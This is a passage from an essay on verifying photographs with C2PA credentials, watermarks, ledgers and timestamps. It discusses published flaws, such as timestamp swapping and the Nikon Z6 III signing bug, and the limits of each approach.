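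Fingerprints are also hard to maintain over time. If experts abandon a fingerprint method as insecure, a database may be unable to convert its old entries, because computing new fingerprints requires the original pictures. An append-only ledger would have the same problem.

### Making real pictures look fake

The study calls an attack a "reversal" if it makes real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. One version needs no technical skill. Suppose an official wants to discredit the flood picture. He uses an AI editing tool to repaint an unimportant patch of wall. The tool accurately records that AI modified the image and adds its watermark. When he posts the result, a simple checker that reads only the watermark labels the picture as AI-generated.

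Every signature in this attack is genuine. As a defence, Young and colleagues propose showing more of the record, specifically a thumbnail of the original and an outline of the area that changed, so that a reader can see the water was in the picture all along. This defence requires the manifest, so a platform that removes the manifest but keeps an "AI" label makes the attack easier.

In the opposite attack, an attacker removes the marks from an AI-generated image and signs it as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. In a third attack, the attacker changes the date in a photograph's unsigned metadata to present an old disaster as a new one. A validator can defeat this third attack by ignoring unsigned metadata.

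### One manifest store or many

A store that held the photographer's original manifest, with its date, would help against the official with the AI editing tool. Young and colleagues suggest a distributed system for this but leave its design as an open research question. It could be a central collection of stores or a decentralised version.

A central collection would be easy to search because readers would know where to look. But its operator could see a large share of the world's searches, and could block access or go out of business. C2PA thinks a single store for everything is unlikely. It expects federations, such as a group of broadcasters that share a search service, linked to each other by the common interface. This arrangement is decentralised and doesn't need a blockchain. A reader with an unfamiliar picture may still have to query several federations, and will miss the record if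 it belongs to one that their software isn't set up to search.

A shared ledger could fill that gap by listing which store holds the record for each watermark number. A directory run by C2PA or a group of archives could do the same more simply. A ledger is less suited to fingerprints, because ledgers normally find entries by exact key. Checking every fingerprint within 3 bits of a given one would take 43,745 separate queries, so in practice someone would have to build a separate search index.

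C2PA also recommends that creators be able to redact or remove what a store holds about them. A ledger for this purpose should therefore hold only hashes and pointers, and the manifests should be kept in ordinary stores that can delete them.

### The Birthmark Standard

In *The Birthmark Standard*, Ryan (2026) proposes a ledger to solve lost metadata. A coalition of press-freedom and fact-checking organizations would run it, and he names WITNESS, the Committee to Protect Journalists, the International Fact-Checking Network and Reporters Without Borders as suitable members. He would leave out Reuters, AP and the BBC because producing news gives them a conflict of interest. The coalition does not exist yet, but Ryan has built a prototype from a camera sensor and a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer.

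The camera would compute a SHA-256 hash of the pixels and send it to two independent servers, together with an encrypted token derived from the camera's sensor. The servers would pass the token, but not the hash, to the manufacturer, which would confirm that it came from a genuine camera. The ledger would then store the hash and a time rounded to ten minutes, with nothing to identify the camera. Each record takes 153 bytes, so a million photographs a day would add about 56 gigabytes a year. This separation would protect photographers in danger, since no single party could connect a camera to a picture.

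Verification from pixels alone still works if a platform removes the metadata and leaves every pixel unchanged, because the hash still matches. It also matches after conversion between formats that preserve pixels exactly, such as PNG and TIFF. JPEG recompression, resizing and cropping change pixels, so the match fails, although Ryan says that verification survives "format conversion, and all forms of social media processing". Two programs can even decode the same JPEG into slightly different pixels, so the standard would also have to specify the decoder.

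Edited pictures can have their own records that link back to the original, but somebody has to register each new version. Ryan mentions as future work that social platforms could automatically register every altered copy. That would solve the problem, but it undercuts his claim that readers could check pictures with a browser extension, without the platforms' help. A platform willing to register every copy could also attach a C2PA manifest to it. If platforms don't cooperate, Birthmark would need a fingerprint or a watermark to find its records, and Ryan reports no match rate for pictures downloaded from a social network.

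## Trust in signing keys, timestamps and what the camera saw

A reader who has recovered the flood picture's manifest still has to decide whether to believe it. A valid signature doesn't show that the rightful owner still controlled the key when the manifest was signed, or that the street was flooded.

### Who vouches for a key

C2PA has a short trust list of approved certificate authorities, on which Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, counted 26 certificates. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, a company that applies to the programme signs a legal agreement and describes its product's security, including how the product creates and stores keys. C2PA then assigns the product one of two assurance levels. Each certificate states a level, which a validator can read.

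Accounts differ on how strictly C2PA checks all this. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* likens the programme to those that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices, and C2PA refers to "a conformance and security evaluation". But Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a set of notes from a talk, reports that applicants in the first phase assert their own compliance, because audits are complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly. The accounts are compatible if C2PA's staff mainly review what a company has written about its own product. Such a review would be stricter than accepting a company's promise but much less strict than testing the product in a laboratory.

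Critics also object to who holds power in C2PA. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that C2PA claims not to judge content, yet certified authorities decide which signals count as fully trusted. Device makers also have a large say. Canon (2026) offers news organisations a single system that issues certificates, applies timestamps and verifies the results. Sony co-chairs the committee that steers C2PA. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, photographers pay $24.99 a year for the licence that lets a Sony camera sign.

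Anyone could publish a public key on a ledger without asking C2PA or Canon. But a stranger could then publish one under the name "Reuters photo desk", and readers would need a way to tell it from the real one. They would be relying on the authority that certified Reuters' website if Reuters listed its key there, or on a coalition of press groups if the coalition vouched for the key. Somebody has to connect a key to a person or a device, and a ledger's operators don't do that by copying entries. Numbers runs its own blockchain but still uses Truepic's certificates for its C2PA signatures.

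A ledger can give a key a public history, though. Suppose an anonymous photographer has signed 400 pictures from one city with the same key since 2023, and investigators have confirmed many of them. The next picture she signs with it deserves some trust, even if no authority knows her name. A website with her signed and timestamped pictures would provide the same history for as long as it stayed online.

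C2PA lets anyone who builds a validator for a special purpose add authorities beyond those on C2PA's own list. IPTC, an industry body that knows the broadcasters, keeps a separate list of verified news publishers, including AFP, France Télévisions and RTÉ. It publishes the list without a blockchain, as an ordinary file that validators can download.

### The security analysis of April 2026

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member is at the US National Security Agency. Neal Krawetz, who runs the forensics site Hacker Factor, had already led much of the public criticism of C2PA, according to Goedecke.

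Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. They also built a formal mathematical model of the messages between signer, timestamp authority and validator, and used software to search it for cases where the parties end up disagreeing.

By their count, C2PA makes only two security promises: a validator can detect tampering with the manifest, and it can detect changes to the parts of the file that the manifest's hash covers. They add three goals they consider essential. Signer and validator should agree on the timestamp, validators should agree with one another, and the hash should cover the whole file. They conclude that C2PA meets none of the five.

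The gap in revocation is the most serious because it undermines every other check. When a key leaks, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate, but the specification doesn't require validators to check whether it has been revoked. A conforming validator may therefore accept anything a forger signs with the stolen key. C2PA made the check optional to protect readers' privacy, but the specification also forbids a more private method, in which software downloads a full list of revoked certificates and checks it on the reader's device.

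Someone can remove a record's timestamp and attach another, because the stamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to the stamp. Validators then display the new date without a warning. An honest timestamp authority stamps only the current time, so a new stamp from it can make a record look newer but not older. Someone could still use one to pass off a video signed in 2024 as last week's.

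The specification also lets signers exclude parts of a file from the hash, for example so that a photographer can later delete the location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded GPS coordinates. The researchers changed the coordinates in one picture, and a conforming validator displayed the false location. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, the security researcher David Buchanan (2026) showed in October that a valid timestamp does not protect the excluded parts either. A hash of the whole file, on a ledger or in a publisher's database, would expose such changes, but it would also flag every legitimate deletion.

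Some credentials lapse. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. C2PA says software can validate manifests indefinitely, but this depends on a timestamp and on validators that still recognise the old authorities.

Golaszewski and colleagues also found that the conformance programme relies largely on self-reported compliance, does not examine source code or product behaviour, and sets no security requirements for validators. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. This is a fair warning about a "trusted" result from today's validators, but a weaker criticism of the basic design, since C2PA could make revocation checks compulsory and bind timestamps more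 tightly without starting again.

Version 2.3 of the specification (January 2026) and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, though the researchers don't identify which in their summary. They say version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their concerns. C2PA does not seem to have published a reply. In its existing guidance, it defends part of the design by noting that software can fetch a certificate's revocation status at signing, so readers don't have to check it later. But a thief who signs with a stolen key before the owner notices the leak will also get a clean status.

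### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon released C2PA signing for its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode let the camera sign a picture from another camera. Nikon temporarily suspended its Authenticity Service, and Nikon Rumors published the company's notice on 5 September (*Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service*, 2025). Horshack later got the Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

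PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes an email that Nikon sent to users later that month, telling them that the certificates already on their cameras "will be invalidated" and that credentials on the affected pictures could no longer prove provenance. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. The email gives no exact day, but PetaPixel reported on 22 September that Horshack's images already failed when he forced a validator to check for revocation. The researchers' own summary, dated 23 April 2026, places the revocation more than six months earlier, which also fits September better than November.

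Revocation had little visible effect because public validators did not check for it by default. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested Horshack's AI image, Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid, a second validator reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. Cameras already set up for C2PA could also keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service.

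A ledger would not have preserved trust in the genuine photographs, because the flaw existed from the first day. An entry from 30 August might belong to a real picture or a forgery, and Nikon had to withdraw the credentials of both.

Other makers have had the same trouble. In August 2026, Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* showed that an AI-generated image could carry a valid credential from Google's Pixel camera app.

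### When a key leaks

Dates help far more when a key was safe at first and leaked later. Suppose a photographer's camera signs the flood picture in March, and she anchors a hash of the signed manifest to a ledger that day. In June a thief copies the camera's private key. In July he signs a fake with it and writes a February date into the manifest. The certificate authority then revokes the certificate, effective from June.

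Both signatures verify, so without outside evidence of the date, a reader has to accept both pictures or reject both. The ledger lets the reader tell them apart, because the real manifest has an entry from March and the fake manifest can't have one from before July.

The ledger entry has to cover the signature as well as the picture. A hash of the pixels alone would show that the picture existed in March, but not that the camera had signed it by then. A forger could record a hash of a fake's pixels in March, sign the fake with the stolen key in July, and make the signature appear to date from March.

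A timestamp authority provides the same protection if its stamp covers the signature. The photographer has a stamp from March, and the thief cannot get one dated before July. C2PA already uses such timestamps. The Content Authenticity Initiative explains that they let a validator confirm that a signature predates the revocation of its certificate.

The photographer still needs to keep her March timestamp. If someone replaces it with one from August, her picture will appear to postdate the theft, and a strict validator will reject it along with the fake. Golaszewski and colleagues propose recording timestamps in signed assertions, which would make a swap detectable. With a ledger, someone could add an August entry but not remove the March one, so a search for the earliest entry would still find it. A manifest store that kept the original timestamp would work as well.

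Neither method helps if nobody knows when the key leaked. If the owner notices the leak only in September and the authority revokes the certificate from that date, the July forgery still passes because its timestamp is genuine and predates the revocation.

An independent ledger adds most when the timestamp authority can't be trusted. A dishonest operator could give the July forgery a February stamp, and so could a thief with the authority's private key. Once such a theft became known, readers would have to doubt the authority's genuine stamps too. To backdate an entry on Bitcoin, a forger would have to rewrite months of records that thousands of computers hold.

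The certificate authority and the timestamp authority may also be the same company. DigiCert (2025) says it provides both services for C2PA, so a serious enough breach could give a forger a certificate and a matching date. Timestamps from two unrelated authorities would remove much of this risk, because the forger would have to compromise both. Bitcoin goes further because its dates don't depend on any company keeping a key secret.

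A timestamp authority that shuts down does less harm, because its stamps are in the files and software can still check them with saved certificates. Over decades, though, validators may drop old authorities and cryptographic methods may weaken, so an archive has to stamp its records again before that happens. A ledger entry doesn't expire with a certificate, though its hash method may weaken too. For war crimes evidence that may wait twenty years for a trial, adding a Bitcoin entry to an ordinary timestamp is an inexpensive precaution.

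### Logging certificates without a blockchain

C2PA could borrow another remedy from Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates. It could require every authority on its trust list to log the certificates that authority issues. Canon could then watch the log for certificates in its name that it had never requested. A second log could list revoked certificates with the date from which each revocation applied. Validators could download that list, so nobody would learn which picture a reader was checking. C2PA would first have to lift its ban on revocation lists.

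None of this needs a blockchain. If checks had been compulsory, the logs would have settled the contradictory results for Horshack's image. They would not have stopped the camera from signing it, since Nikon's certificates were genuine. If each camera had its own certificate, the logs might also expose photographers, because outsiders could use the certificate to link pictures from the same camera.

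A certificate log can't date a picture, so it would have to be paired with a timestamp. In the example of the leaked key, the log would show that the certificate became unreliable in June, and the timestamp would show when the camera signed. Together they do what the ledger did in that example, unless the timestamp authority fails. The authority could reduce that risk by logging its own stamps and recording one hash of the log on a ledger each day, instead of making a ledger entry for every picture. A stamp dated February but missing from February's log could then be identified as false.

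### A real camera and a false scene

Even if every key is safe and every date is right, someone can show an AI-generated flood on a large monitor and photograph it with a genuine C2PA camera. The camera signs the picture, the timestamp authority dates it, and the ledger keeps the entry permanently. A film crew could also get a signed picture of a fake flood by flooding a real street with hoses. Better record-keeping can't solve this, which is known as the oracle problem. The Content Authenticity Initiative acknowledges this limit for C2PA cameras, and Ryan acknowledges it for his Birthmark design.

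Secure hardware protects the path from the sensor to the signature. In Apple's Reference Image mode, the sensor signs the pixels before the phone's operating system receives them. Sam Gregory explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) that each sensor creates its own key pair in the factory and never releases the private key. If the user chooses to publish the picture, Apple's servers check the signature, turn the raw data into a viewable image and sign the result.

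Apple also sets an earliest and a latest time for each capture. The phone collects a signed time token about every 15 minutes on average, and the sensor signs the latest one together with the pixels. After the shot, the phone requests another token. A picture with tokens from 14:05 and 14:21 must have been taken between those times. An ordinary timestamp or ledger entry gives only the latest time. A blockchain could also supply the earliest time if the camera signed the hash of a recent block, since nobody can predict that hash.

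A photo of the monitor would still pass as genuine, because the sensor would accurately record the light from the screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers soon raised this objection. Apple analyses the raw data for signs of fraud, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether this includes photographed screens. If a fake gets through, Apple can revoke that picture or every picture from the same sensor. The drawback is that Apple certifies the sensors, supplies the time, processes the pictures and decides which ones to revoke.

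Sony offers a more direct check, which uses extra sensor data to tell whether the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject or a flat screen. It would probably catch the monitor but not the film crew, because the crew's street and water are real. Sony states that its reports do not verify whether a photo shows what it is claimed to show. The system covers only still photographs.

With location data, the monitor trick would take more work, because the forger would have to carry the screen to the right street or falsify the coordinates. But a hostile government could use the same data to find out where a photographer stood. Gregory sees it as an advantage of Apple's Reference Image that it doesn't rely on location.

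Photographs from several independent witnesses are often better evidence than a photograph from one well-protected camera. To fake six photographs of a flood taken from different places, a forger has to make the water level, parked cars and shadows agree in all of them. If the photographs were timestamped before any of them became public, it is less likely that one witness copied another. Either a ledger or a timestamp authority can supply the timestamps, but neither can show that the six witnesses are separate people. One person can open six accounts on a public blockchain in minutes, so somebody still has to find out who the witnesses are.

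Starling Lab's Authenticated Attributes is a database for recording the results of that sort of investigation. Reviewers attach signed, timestamped statements to a file's identifier. One investigator might record that she matched a shopfront in the flood picture to satellite images, and a hydrologist might add that the river gauge was normal that night. The timestamps make it hard for either to change a finding unnoticed after someone challenges it. A signature only identifies who made the statement, and an expert can still be mistaken or dishonest. But a reader who sees both findings has a reason to suspect the film crew, even though the camera's signature is valid.
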